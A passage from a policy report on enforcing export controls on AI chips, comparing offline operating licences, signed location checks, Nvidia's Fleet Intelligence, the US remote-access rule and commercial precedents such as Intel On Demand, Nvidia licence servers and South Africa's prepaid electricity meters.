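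He proposes auditing the finished design, then taking apart a random sample of manufactured chips and comparing images of them with the design. If the change were in every chip, any sample would contain it, but an examiner would still have to recognise it among 80 billion transistors. O'Gara and colleagues note that growing complexity makes such a change easier to hide. If the control is a separate part, someone could also divert chips before the factory attaches it. Petrie and Aarne would make this harder by building the control into the main chip.

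An attacker who left the chip alone and went after the licences would still face the replay protection and quorum signing already described.

### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack more expensive, while tamper-evident hardware leaves a mark that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, though it may do nothing to stop the attack. CNAS considers tamper evidence a promising next step for AI chips because it is relatively feasible, and thinks it could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

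Tamper evidence works well against large-scale tampering. If an owner had unlocked 10,000 of the 100,000 chips in a cluster, an inspector who examined 22 at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one unlocked chip. If the inspector recognised only half of the unlocked chips they examined, they would need to examine 45 to have the same chance of detecting one.

Recognizing tampering may be the harder part of inspection. Anderson describes banks that sent a guard to watch the engineer who serviced the security modules protecting customers' PINs. The guard usually could not tell a repair from an attack. An inspector of AI chips would need enough training and equipment to tell the difference.

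Nobody will inspect a smuggled chip in a hidden data centre, or chips in a state that has expelled its inspectors, so a broken seal has no effect in either case. Petrie and Aarne make a related distinction between past and future use. Evidence of tampering is enough to check claims about what chips have done, because a large deception would come to light. Enforcing a promise about what chips will do requires protection that still works when the owner no longer minds being discovered. An operating licence is meant to limit future use, so evidence of tampering is not enough in the cases where licensing is supposed to help most.

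Hardware can fill the gap by reacting to an attack. Some security modules already erase their keys when someone opens the case. An AI chip could erase a key it needs to start, or blow fuses that disable it permanently. O'Gara and colleagues identify several difficulties:

- Sensors need power, so they might stop working while a chip is in transit or unplugged. A battery could keep them running. Alternatively, the chip could derive its key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure, so that damage to the enclosure would also destroy the key.
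- AI chips draw hundreds of watts, and an enclosure has to let the heat out without creating a way in. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices.
- False alarms would destroy honest owners' chips. If each chip's sensors gave a false alarm once in a thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year.

Shipping alone can set off these defences. Anderson notes that aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and that a device that destroys itself when frozen cannot be shipped reliably through normal channels. His group bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival.

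### How strong current hardware is

The evidence on today's AI chips is discouraging. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that even the H100 has no sealed record of its use. It also finds that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the scope of its confidential-computing protections, which shield a customer's code and data. Ansari adds that researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's SGX, an older technology for isolating sensitive programs on ordinary processors.

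No AI chip is known to have a licence check, so this evidence doesn't show how one would fare. It does mean that a designer can't assume that features built to protect cloud customers from one another will also restrain the machine's owner. Ansari quotes a warning in the RAND working paper that these features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

Security modules for banks and governments give more reason for optimism. According to Anderson, the best of them withstand every known type of physical attack. He and his students tried hard to break one, the IBM 4758, between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way to defeat its hardware. They did find flaws in its banking software's commands that could make it reveal PINs or keys.

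The module had the highest rating available under the US government standard of its day, and experts often found devices one level below easy to attack. A manufacturer's claim that its chips are "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless it names the level and who tested them. The IBM case also suggests that an authority should worry at least as much about mistakes in the licensing logic as about damage to the hardware, because those mistakes are usually the easiest to exploit again.

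### Whether redundancy favours the defender

Petrie's claim that thousands of blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage remains untested on any manufactured chip. The arithmetic is sensitive to a number that nobody has measured. With the 99.9% success rate per block assumed earlier, an attacker would unlock only about one chip in 22,000. At 99.99%, the attacker would unlock more than a third of them:

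0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Shared flaws also limit how much protection extra blocks can add. If there were a 1% chance that one method could defeat every block, adding more blocks of the same kind could not reduce the overall risk below 1%.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room in each block for defences against electrical disturbance and against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use. Attacks based on power use are less of a concern for Petrie's main block, which contains no secret key, than for his variant with a shared key. Even much larger blocks would fill little of the chip, so space is probably not the main obstacle. But the extra circuits would also use power and take design effort, and Petrie's estimate includes neither.

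Redundancy protects best against an attacker who has to tamper with each chip by hand. It protects much less against a logical error or a compromised factory, which are the failures most likely to unlock 10,000 chips at once.

### What an independent test should measure

Petrie wants researchers with no ties to the manufacturers to attack the system, because a manufacturer may care more about low cost and avoiding disruption for its customers. He also suggests rewards for people who report flaws privately, which the manufacturers would fund if the law allows. CNAS proposes a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. The prize could begin before any licensing firmware exists.

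Testers should record what it costs to unlock the hundredth chip as well as the first, counting labour, equipment and ruined chips. Petrie's figures suggest a pass mark of $100,000 per chip, because a secret project with $1 billion to spend on 10,000 chips could afford any method that costs less. The testers should have the full design documents, since a well-funded attacker might obtain them.

Testers should then run the unlocked chips together on a real training job. A chip that has lost some of its blocks may still start up, but calculate too slowly or make too many errors to be useful in a cluster. The test should also cover chips from several production batches. Anderson warns that a security device can pass a test with one make of memory chip and fail with the same make bought a year later.

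To test tamper evidence, inspectors should examine a mix of altered and untouched chips without knowing which are which. The results would show how many altered chips they miss and how often they accuse an honest owner. Other chips should go through ordinary shipping, heat, repairs and power cuts to find out how many lock or destroy themselves without being attacked.

A test pass would not stay valid indefinitely, because attackers' tools improve. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for about three years. If the manufacturer fixes known flaws in each new generation, that short service life limits the time attackers have to find a flaw. But an old chip can still be valuable to someone who is barred from buying a new one, so testing should continue after most lawful owners have replaced theirs.

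## Online and cloud-based controls compared with offline licences

An offline licence has to keep working on a chip that its owner can attack in private for years. Online check-ins and cloud-based controls require less of the hardware, and companies already use both in some form.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check begins when a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private attestation key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip replied, and the nonce prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance. The time sets a limit on the chip's distance, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

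greatest distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. In practice it would need at least 26, since light in a glass fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond and cables rarely run straight.

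A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy or the chip is slow to sign. Two milliseconds spent on signing add 300 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. If a data centre were 150 km from a border that its chips must not cross, a nearby server would need a reply within one millisecond to show that they hadn't crossed it. Several servers can narrow down the position, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each of them.

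An owner could not cheat by placing a relay beside the server, because the relay would have to pass each nonce to the real chip and wait for the signature, which takes just as long as contacting the chip directly. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's private key and put it in a machine near the server, so location checks depend on that key staying secret.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, rates this use of delay as the most promising method. It finds that software alone could probably implement the method on chips in the near future, at a cost of less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. That is under $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. IAPS suggests that chip designers start with chips at high risk of diversion, and that regulators combine the checks with a central chip register.

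Locating a chip by timing its signed reply doesn't work across an air gap. If a courier brought the reply back an hour after the request was sent, the delay would prove only that the chip was within 540 million km. Inspectors could install a sealed timing device inside the building and have staff carry its signed results outside. These would show that the chips were close to the device, but somebody would still have to check that nobody had moved it.

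### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes, intended to strengthen oversight of how customers buy, install and access its technology. Nvidia now requires "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to run the Fleet Intelligence monitoring software. Customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, where BIS is the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

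Nvidia had tried a narrower version a few weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so Nvidia could put pressure on these companies without a hardware lock.

Nvidia explains in a technical post that operators use the software by installing a small program, called an agent, on their servers. The agent reads data such as temperature, power draw, use and faults, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Each day, or on demand, the service checks the chips' integrity. Each chip signs measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The agent can't change the machine's settings. The service is free, and the agent's code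 is open, so operators can see what it sends.

The signed checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, run the software without attestation, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. For those chips, an auditor has to trust data that has passed through the operator's machines.

Nvidia's technical post also does not explain how the service determines a chip's location. Exame, citing a Reuters report of December 2025, describes a version that estimated the country from the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the November announcement did not give a starting date for the requirement or a precise method for checking location in audits. TechRadar reports that Nvidia has also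 not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

Jacobs doubted that the software would do much against smuggling while it was voluntary, because operators could decline to join. The new requirement removes that choice for foreign neoclouds that want to keep buying from Nvidia. It does not stop smugglers, who have no reason to install the agent.

In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them to get in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It also warned against secret backdoors. Buyers would know about an operating licence, but the licence check would still give hackers a new target.

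An online check-in that locks the chip if no reply arrives is in effect a very short licence sent over a network. If each chip needed a signed reply from the server every hour, the authority could stop a stolen chip within an hour, but a server fault could also stop every honest owner's chips in that time.

### How cloud operators control their customers

Cloud customers never physically handle the chips, so they cannot tamper with them, and the operator can control access with ordinary accounts, contracts and billing records.

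The operator first checks the customer's owners and purposes, much as a licensing authority would. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises data centres to ask specifically whether the customer will train models. It also recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit, suspend or terminate the service.

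Usage records then show how much computing each customer has had. If a company rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days, the bill covers 3.6 million chip-hours, or about 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the 40% rate assumed earlier. The operator can work this out without a new meter. Katten advises adding up the computing for related customers across connected sites, since a company could otherwise divide its work between subsidiaries.

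The operator can close a customer's account and end its jobs within minutes, but that may be too late if the customer has finished training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, and closing the account afterwards would not delete the downloaded copy.

Operators also have a financial reason to ask large customers few questions, because those customers bring in a lot of money. Regulators therefore have to give operators an incentive to check customers carefully, usually by threatening their supply of chips.

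### The US rule on remote access

Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS had advised that US export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice.

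The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology". The main provision, section 744.24, requires an export licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

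TPP stands for total processing performance. It is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. That is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and a run of 10^26 would take the same chips more than ten years. The rule therefore covers rentals much too small for a leading developer's largest runs. WilmerHale calls the rule's threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US measure that the new rule rescinds, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

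Separate data centres count together if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, every rental would be under the threshold. But together the 7,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 14 months, if the customer could train one model across them. BIS might then regard the data centres as linked, though no single operator would see the whole run.

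The rule relies on suppliers and operators to investigate their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not show how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers customers outside the listed countries if they train models for a restricted company. The National Law Review (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. The operator then needs authorisation even if somebody else imported the chips. The rule excludes computing used only to recommend products or content, although Katten points out that the preamble seems to contradict this exclusion.

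Operators of existing data centres have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get an export licence if they want to keep serving restricted companies above the threshold. In those 90 days, 5,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and that the bill has not become law. Congress may settle the matter. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence package, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

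### What happens when nobody acts

The table sets the three kinds of control side by side. "Lock" means a mechanism that stops the chip if it misses a check-in.

| | Online check-in | Cloud-based control | Offline licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Suppliers and courts, or the chip if it has a lock | The data centre operator | The chip |
| Speed of stopping | No stop without a lock; with one, at the next missed check-in | Minutes after the operator decides | When loaded and saved licences run out |
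| What the authority learns | The chip's identity and rough location | Who used how many chips and for how long, if the operator shares its records | The most work the licensed chips can do |
| What an honest user suffers if the system fails | A false suspicion, or idle chips if there is a lock | Loss of the account and perhaps of stored work | Idle chips until a new licence arrives |
| Resistance to a hostile owner | Low without a lock, because the owner can disconnect the chip | None if the operator is hostile | Depends on protections that nobody has tested on an AI chip |
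| Coverage of chips a company owns and uses itself | Only if they are on a network | None | Yes, on or off a network |

Cloud-based control appears to be the fastest once the operator decides to act. Somebody first has to discover the problem and persuade or compel the operator to deal with it. That could take months if the operator is in another country and the evidence is disputed.

The three controls differ most in what happens when no one acts. A chip without a lock keeps working after a missed check-in unless someone follows up, and a cloud account stays open unless someone investigates the customer. An offline licence expires on its own, even if the authority never learns that the chip is missing.

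That difference puts honest users at risk, because a late licence can leave their chips idle. The owner of chips without a lock would notice nothing if a check-in server failed for two weeks. An authority that only wants to know where chips are should hesitate to impose that risk, because a location check would provide the information without interrupting anyone's work.

Each control also exposes different information. A cloud operator may hold the customer's name, data and finished model, which a business might not want a regulator to see. An offline licence can reveal little more than which chips the owner wants to run, so it suits owners who want to keep their work confidential.

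### A foreign customer that rents chips

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 20,000 H100s, all lawfully bought, and a Chinese company rents 5,000 of them. The rented chips have a combined TPP of about 79 million, more than six times the threshold in the US rule.

A location check can confirm that every chip is where it should be, but it does not show who is using the chips' computing power. TecnoAndroid makes this point about Fleet Intelligence.

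Offline licences do not help much either, because the operator owns the chips and applies for the licences. If the authority refused the whole batch, it would also stop 15,000 chips that other customers use. If it refused licences for only the 5,000 chips the Chinese company was using, the operator could move that company's work to other chips in the building.

The operator's own checks fit this case best, because the operator knows who pays for the chips and can close one account without affecting the others. But its records may be wrong if it doesn't know who the customer really is. A study by the nonprofit C4ADS found that buyers had used shell companies and research initiatives to get restricted processors into China, according to Tom's Hardware. A company could rent chips through a shell company in the same way, and the operator would record a local customer.

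### A stolen shipment

Suppose instead that thieves steal 1,000 H100s on their way to a lawful buyer. No cloud operator is involved, so customer checks don't help. The thieves will not connect the chips to a check-in server, and the authority will learn only that 1,000 expected chips have not checked in.

Offline licences work well against chip theft. If the manufacturer ships the chips without any allowance, they will not work until someone supplies licences for them. Even if each stolen chip carried one 6.4-day licence, the thieves could perform only about 2.2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

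A dishonest buyer is harder to stop than a thief. Exame reports that US prosecutors described an intermediary company that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, some of which allegedly went on to China. Such a company could register its chips, pose as their lawful user and forward the licence files to the actual user. The chips would accept the files because a basic licence does not depend on where the chip is.

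A location check could expose the use of replica servers like those in the prosecutors' account. A replica could not sign a challenge without a real chip's key, and a real chip in China could not answer a server in Malaysia fast enough to seem local. However, chips that failed the check could go on working unless the authority made passing it a condition of the next licence.

### A classified, air-gapped cluster

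Of the three controls, only an offline licence could work on 10,000 H100s that a government runs in a secret facility. No check-in server can reach the chips, and no outside party can check the customer because the operator and the user are the same organisation.

Offline licensing would tell the authority only how much computation the site could perform. If the authority signed four 6.4-day licences for each chip, the site could perform about 8.8 × 10^24 operations at 40% of peak and up to 2.2 × 10^25 at full speed. The authority would probably struggle to get inspectors in to look for unlicensed chips or signs of tampering.

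Getting the government to accept the scheme may be harder than making it work. A state is unlikely to let a foreign authority decide whether its defence computers run. Licences that the state signs itself would give other countries no assurance. They might still be useful to the state, since a stolen chip would stop working and nobody could run the cluster for long without official approval.

### Renting chips to China instead of selling them

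Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who work on AI policy, have argued that the United States should rent chips to Chinese companies instead of selling them. Rented chips would stay in a data centre outside China, where an operator could record their use. The operator could also cut off access if the customer lied or relations between the countries got worse, whereas a seller has to decide once for the chip's whole life.

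A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak for three years perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. If the chips are sold and the seller regrets it after a month, nearly all of that computing is still to come, whereas a rental customer whose account is closed after a month has had only about 10^24 operations. Renting also earns money for American and allied companies and gives Chinese customers less reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

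Opponents can reply that customers want computing power rather than the chips themselves, and that a Chinese company can train the same dangerous model on rented chips as it could at home. The operator can stop the work only if it notices in time, and section 744.24 exists because US officials did not want to leave large rentals to operators' judgement. Renting also gives China less than it may want. A Chinese company that expects to lose access in a crisis could rent foreign chips for now and still help to pay for domestic ones.

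Renting looks better at avoiding the permanent loss of control that comes with selling chips than at denying China computing. Neither selling nor unrestricted renting would prevent Chinese companies from doing large training runs, but if some access is acceptable, renting lets the United States reduce it later.

US rules now slightly favour renting chips over buying them. Katten reports that BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, but presumes it will refuse most direct sales to the listed countries. A rental of fewer than about 760 H100s generally falls outside the new control. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

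Offline licences would create an option between selling chips outright and renting them through the cloud. A seller could ship the chips to China, and the authority could stop renewing their licences if it lost confidence in the buyer. That would be easier to reverse than an ordinary sale, but the buyer would have the hardware and could try to break the lock. The authority would also see much less than a cloud operator does. If the buyer has a state's resources, renting to it is safer than selling it licensed chips as long as the protections in the chip remain unproven.

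### Using the controls together

The three cases suggest how an authority could use one control to cover another's weakness. At a networked site, the authority could check each chip's location by requiring a fast, signed reply from the chip before renewing its licence. An owner who smuggled the chips abroad or disconnected them from the network would then lose the next licence. At an air-gapped site, inspectors would have to check the chips' location instead.

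Licences could also put pressure on cloud operators. A foreign operator that ignored the US remote-access rule might lose its future supply of chips, but its existing chips would keep working. If those chips needed operating licences, the authority could ask for customer records and usage totals before each renewal. It would still be hard for the authority to stop one customer without stopping the others, so it would do best to threaten the operator with non-renewal and let the operator close the customer's account.

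The new US rule already produces some of the data such a system would need. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. National Law Review's list of what the reports must contain includes the buyer, destination, product and quantity, but not each chip's device ID, which a chip register would also need.

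Combining controls creates more ways for an honest owner's renewal to fail. If the location check and the licence delivery each failed 1% of the time, independently, almost 2% of renewals would fail. The authority could reduce the harm by issuing one short licence when a check failed and investigating before it expired. A smuggler would get the extra days too, so the authority should not grant a second short licence until it had found the chip.

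Fleet Intelligence could supply part of the evidence for licence renewals on Blackwell and newer chips if Nvidia extended its signed checks to cover licensing firmware. H100s would need a different attestation tool or a visit from an inspector.

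## Commercial precedents in software, chips and electricity meters

Companies have already licensed the use of other machines without staying connected to them. Intel sold files that unlocked parts of a processor, and Nvidia sells time-limited licences for sharing its chips between users. Electricity companies send credit to millions of meters as numbers that customers type in. In 2021, Nvidia also tried to make its graphics cards restrict one kind of work.

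### Intel On Demand

Under a scheme called On Demand, Intel sold some fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors with working circuits that stayed off until the customer paid for them. Intel listed the extras as a security upgrade, several accelerators for handling data and a storage feature. Customers could buy a function once, during manufacture or later, or pay by use through companies such as HPE and Lenovo.

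Each Intel On Demand activation key worked on one processor. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes how customers read the "protected identification number" of every processor in a server, download a key from Lenovo's website and upload it through the server's management software.

Box, an Intel engineer, writes in notes for the Linux operating system that the processor first stored a certificate in its permanent memory. The customer then supplied a second file for the function they had bought. The hardware used the certificate to check that this file was genuine, then changed the processor's settings, and the function became available after the power was turned off and on again. The Linux kernel documentation describes the certificate as write-only, so software on the server could supply it but not read it back.

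None of these steps requires the processor to contact Intel, so staff could presumably carry the files into an air-gapped site. On Demand therefore put much of Petrie's firmware check into a commercial product, including the device ID and the test that a file is genuine. But a one-time activation never expired, so the processor did not have to count down an allowance or remember which files it had used. A Xeon without the extras also still worked as an ordinary processor.

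Intel appears to have dropped On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have the feature. Both articles infer that the product has ended from these signs, not from an announcement by Intel.

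According to Tom's Hardware, the problem was that customers objected to paying again for circuits they already owned, and it is unclear whether On Demand ever sold well. Intel had met the same reaction about 15 years earlier, when it sold codes that unlocked extra memory and processing features on a cheap Pentium. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* says that Intel soon withdrew that offer too.

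Buyers of AI chips would have more to complain about, since a missing operating licence would stop the whole chip. A government could make licences compulsory, but a manufacturer might still lose foreign customers to a rival whose chips had no lock. The issuer may also give up, as On Demand's did. A permanent activation needs nothing more from the issuer, but if a licensing authority closed, every chip that depended on it would stop once the owner's licences ran out.

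### Nvidia's licence servers

Nvidia already slows down chips whose users lack a software licence. Its virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a physical chip, and each machine must normally obtain a licence when it starts. The check is in Nvidia's driver and other software on the customer's machines, so it lacks the hardware protection that Petrie wants for AI chips.

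Nvidia's *License System User Guide* describes three ways to supply the licences.

| | Cloud-hosted server | Customer-hosted server | File on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the server | Nvidia | The customer | Nobody; there is no server |
| Connection the machine needs | To Nvidia's server | To the customer's own server | None |
| How licences arrive | Through Nvidia's online portal | Staff download a file from the portal and upload it to the server | Staff install a file on each machine |

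The customer-hosted license server has no connection to Nvidia, so it suits a private network. Customers can link up to nine of these servers so that another takes over if one fails. A machine on an air-gapped network can use its own license file instead of a server.

A machine that gets its licence from a server borrows it for one day by default. The customer can set this period to anything from 10 minutes to seven days, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. Petrie's 6.4-day sample licence would fall within that range.

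If Nvidia refused further licences, a disconnected customer's own server could keep lending out the ones it had, whatever the borrowing period, until the server's licence file expired three years after the customer downloaded it. If a licensing authority gave a similar file to an air-gapped cluster of 100,000 H100s, the owner could complete 37 training runs of 10^26 FLOP before it expired, at the speeds assumed earlier. Short licences on each chip would not prevent this, so the authority would have to limit the total allowance held at the site.

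Nvidia's software lets a virtual machine that cannot get a licence start at full speed. After 20 minutes, the software caps the display at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs for its chips rely on. After 24 hours, the cap drops to three frames a second and CUDA stops working. Full performance returns when the machine gets a licence, though users may have to restart their programs.

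Nvidia's licensing gives an honest customer a day to fix a fault before AI work stops completely. Nvidia counts the time from startup, so a restart appears to begin a new grace period. An office worker would gain little from restarting a computer every 20 minutes, but a banned AI developer could gain a great deal if an AI chip's grace period worked the same way.

Nvidia's support pages also show how licensing can fail for ordinary reasons:

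- A machine fails to get a licence if its clock differs from the server's by more than 10 minutes. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* gives a missed change to or from summer time as a common cause.
- An air-gapped Windows machine may lack the root certificates it needs to check Nvidia's signatures, because these usually arrive with Windows updates. Nvidia's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* explains that such a machine fails to obtain a licence even if staff copy the right file onto it.
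- If somebody cuts the power to a virtual machine, its licence can stay on loan for seven days. Nvidia warns that a site with many such shutdowns can run out of licences, and recommends a shorter borrowing period.

Petrie's clock-cycle licences would avoid the first problem because they carry no date, but the certificate problem is more relevant to his design. A courier could deliver a valid operating licence and the cluster could still stop because another file was missing, so an authority should test the whole procedure at a site that never receives automatic updates.

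Nvidia enforces some of its licence terms only by contract. When several people share one virtual GPU under its licence for office applications, the software requires a licence for only one of them, and the contract covers the rest. For some other uses, the software requires no licence at all, and Nvidia's status tool shows the product as licensed even if the machine has never obtained one. Nvidia can accept this because its customers are mostly businesses that it can find and sue.

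### How a prepaid electricity meter accepts credit

Prepaid electricity meters work most like an offline operating licence would. Many follow the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), a common format for sending credit to meters. According to Creamer Media's *Eskom reports initial success in avoiding prepaid meter catastrophe* (2023), 70 million are in use worldwide. About 12 million are in South Africa, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *COGTA committee concerned about looming deadline*.

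A customer with a prepaid electricity meter buys credit and receives a 20-digit token. The customer types the token into the meter, which adds the credit and cuts the supply when the credit runs out. The meter needs no communication link to the electricity company. *Token Identifier (TID)*, from the STS Association, which maintains the standard, shows how the token's 66 bits are divided.

| Part of the token | Bits | Use |
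|---|---|---|
| Class and subclass | 6 | The kind of token, such as electricity credit |
| Random number | 4 | Variation between tokens |
| Token identifier | 24 | The minute in which the seller made the token |
| Amount | 16 | The credit to add |
| Checksum | 16 | Detection of typing errors and altered tokens |

Sixty-six bits fit into 20 digits because 2^66 is about 7.4 × 10^19. The seller encrypts each credit token with a secret key that matches one meter, so a neighbour's meter rejects it. The STS Association explains that only general tokens, such as those for testing, are unencrypted, because they have to work in any meter.

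The tokens are too short for the public-key signatures that Petrie would use. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, or about 155 digits for a customer to type. STS therefore needs a secret key in every meter, and anyone who extracts a meter's key could create credit for that meter. An AI chip reads its licence from a file, so it can use longer signatures and avoid this weakness.

Meters also stay in use for so long that old cryptography is hard to retire. The 2018 edition of the international standard (IEC, 2018) added a cipher with 128-bit keys but kept DES, a cipher from the 1970s, for one method of generating keys. This should be less of a problem for AI chips if most owners replace them after about three years.

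The token identifier prevents customers from using the same credit twice. It is the number of minutes between 1 January 1993 and the sale, so a token made at 15:49 on 11 December 2016 has the identifier 12,593,749. A meter rejects any identifier that it has already accepted or that is too old. Petrie's rising licence numbers also prevent reuse, but they increase only when the authority issues a licence, rather than every minute like the STS identifier.

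### When the identifiers ran out

A 24-bit counter that counts minutes reaches its limit of 16,777,215 after nearly 32 years. The count that began in 1993 reached that limit at 20:15 on 24 November 2024 and returned to zero. The STS Association warned that each electricity meter would treat every later token as an old one and reject it until the meter was updated, even if its owner had always paid.

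Most customers had to update their meters by hand. According to The Citizen's *Eskom makes technical breakthrough*, they typed in a code that came with an electricity purchase. The code moved the meter to a new key so that old tokens would not work again when the count restarted. Customers could check the update by entering a fixed 20-digit number, printed in North West Newspapers' *Is your prepaid meter updated*, which made the meter display its key version. The STS Association says meters that now count from 2014 will reach their next limit in November 2045.

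Eskom, South Africa's state-owned electricity company, started its updates about 15 months before the deadline. In October 2024 it ruled out an extension, as SAnews' *Eskom calls on prepaid customers to update meters before 24 November deadline* (2024) reported. After the deadline it gave the remaining customers until 13 December to come forward.

Shortly before the deadline, officials told South Africa's Parliament that 8.5% of the country's meters still needed an update. Three days after the deadline, Eskom (2024) announced that it had converted all its customers, but the same statement counted only about 5.5 million of 7.25 million customers as having updated and bought electricity since. Another 1.7 million were "zero buyers", with no recorded purchases. In January 2025 Eskom told Daily Maverick that it had recoded 5.64 million meters, which left 1.61 million, or 22%, still to be recoded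 (*Eskom to get tough on illegal connections with fines and prosecution*, 2025).

The official numbers seem inconsistent because they measure different things. MyBroadband reports that Eskom had "pre-coded" nearly every meter in advance, but households still had to enter the codes. An AI licensing authority that replaced a signing key could similarly overstate its progress if it counted the updates it had sent out. It should count the chips that have accepted a licence signed with the new key.

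Many of the households that missed the update were probably not paying for electricity. Some had bypassed their meters, bought illegal tokens or connected themselves to the grid without a meter. According to MyBroadband, the electricity minister's estimate of two million illegal users roughly matches the number of customers who missed the deadline. The deadline did not cut off households that had wired around their meters, because they did not need new tokens. Likewise, refusing a licence would not stop an AI chip if its owner had disabled the mechanism that halts it when it has no valid licence.

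The deadline helped Eskom find people who were cheating. About 400,000 customers who had not been buying electricity began paying for it, and Eskom began checking every household with no recorded purchases. A licensing authority could similarly send an inspector to check any registered chip that stopped using licences. The chip might be broken or switched off, but it might also be running without them.

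BusinessTech's *Eskom catches 400,000 non-paying customers in its net* reports that a household could still update a meter after the deadline if it could get the codes, and Johannesburg's electricity company gave customers until the end of May 2025. The owner of an AI chip that had used up its spare fuses could not recover this way, because no code can restore a blown fuse.

### Illegal tokens from the official system

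Criminals also obtained electricity credit by attacking the systems that make the tokens. Eskom once sold credit through machines that could produce tokens offline. Some of these machines were lost or stolen, and people used them to sell illegal tokens, a practice known as ghost vending. Eskom introduced an online vending system in 2008 to stop this, as MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* explains.

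Investigators found that somebody had later breached the online system and used it to make illegal tokens in bulk. Eskom suspected some of its own staff, and disclosed the breach in December 2024. By January 2026 it was assuring customers that there had been no new breaches, according to SAnews' *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system* (2026).

Business Day's *The enemy within* (2025) reports that Eskom lost R7.1 billion to electricity theft in the year to March 2025. That figure includes ghost vending, illegal connections and other theft, so it does not show what the breach alone cost.

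A meter cannot distinguish an illegal token from a legal one if both come from the official system. Similarly, an AI chip could not detect a licence that an insider had improperly signed using the authority's equipment. Eskom's experience strengthens the case for quorum signing and for keeping the signing key away from the servers that deliver licences.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

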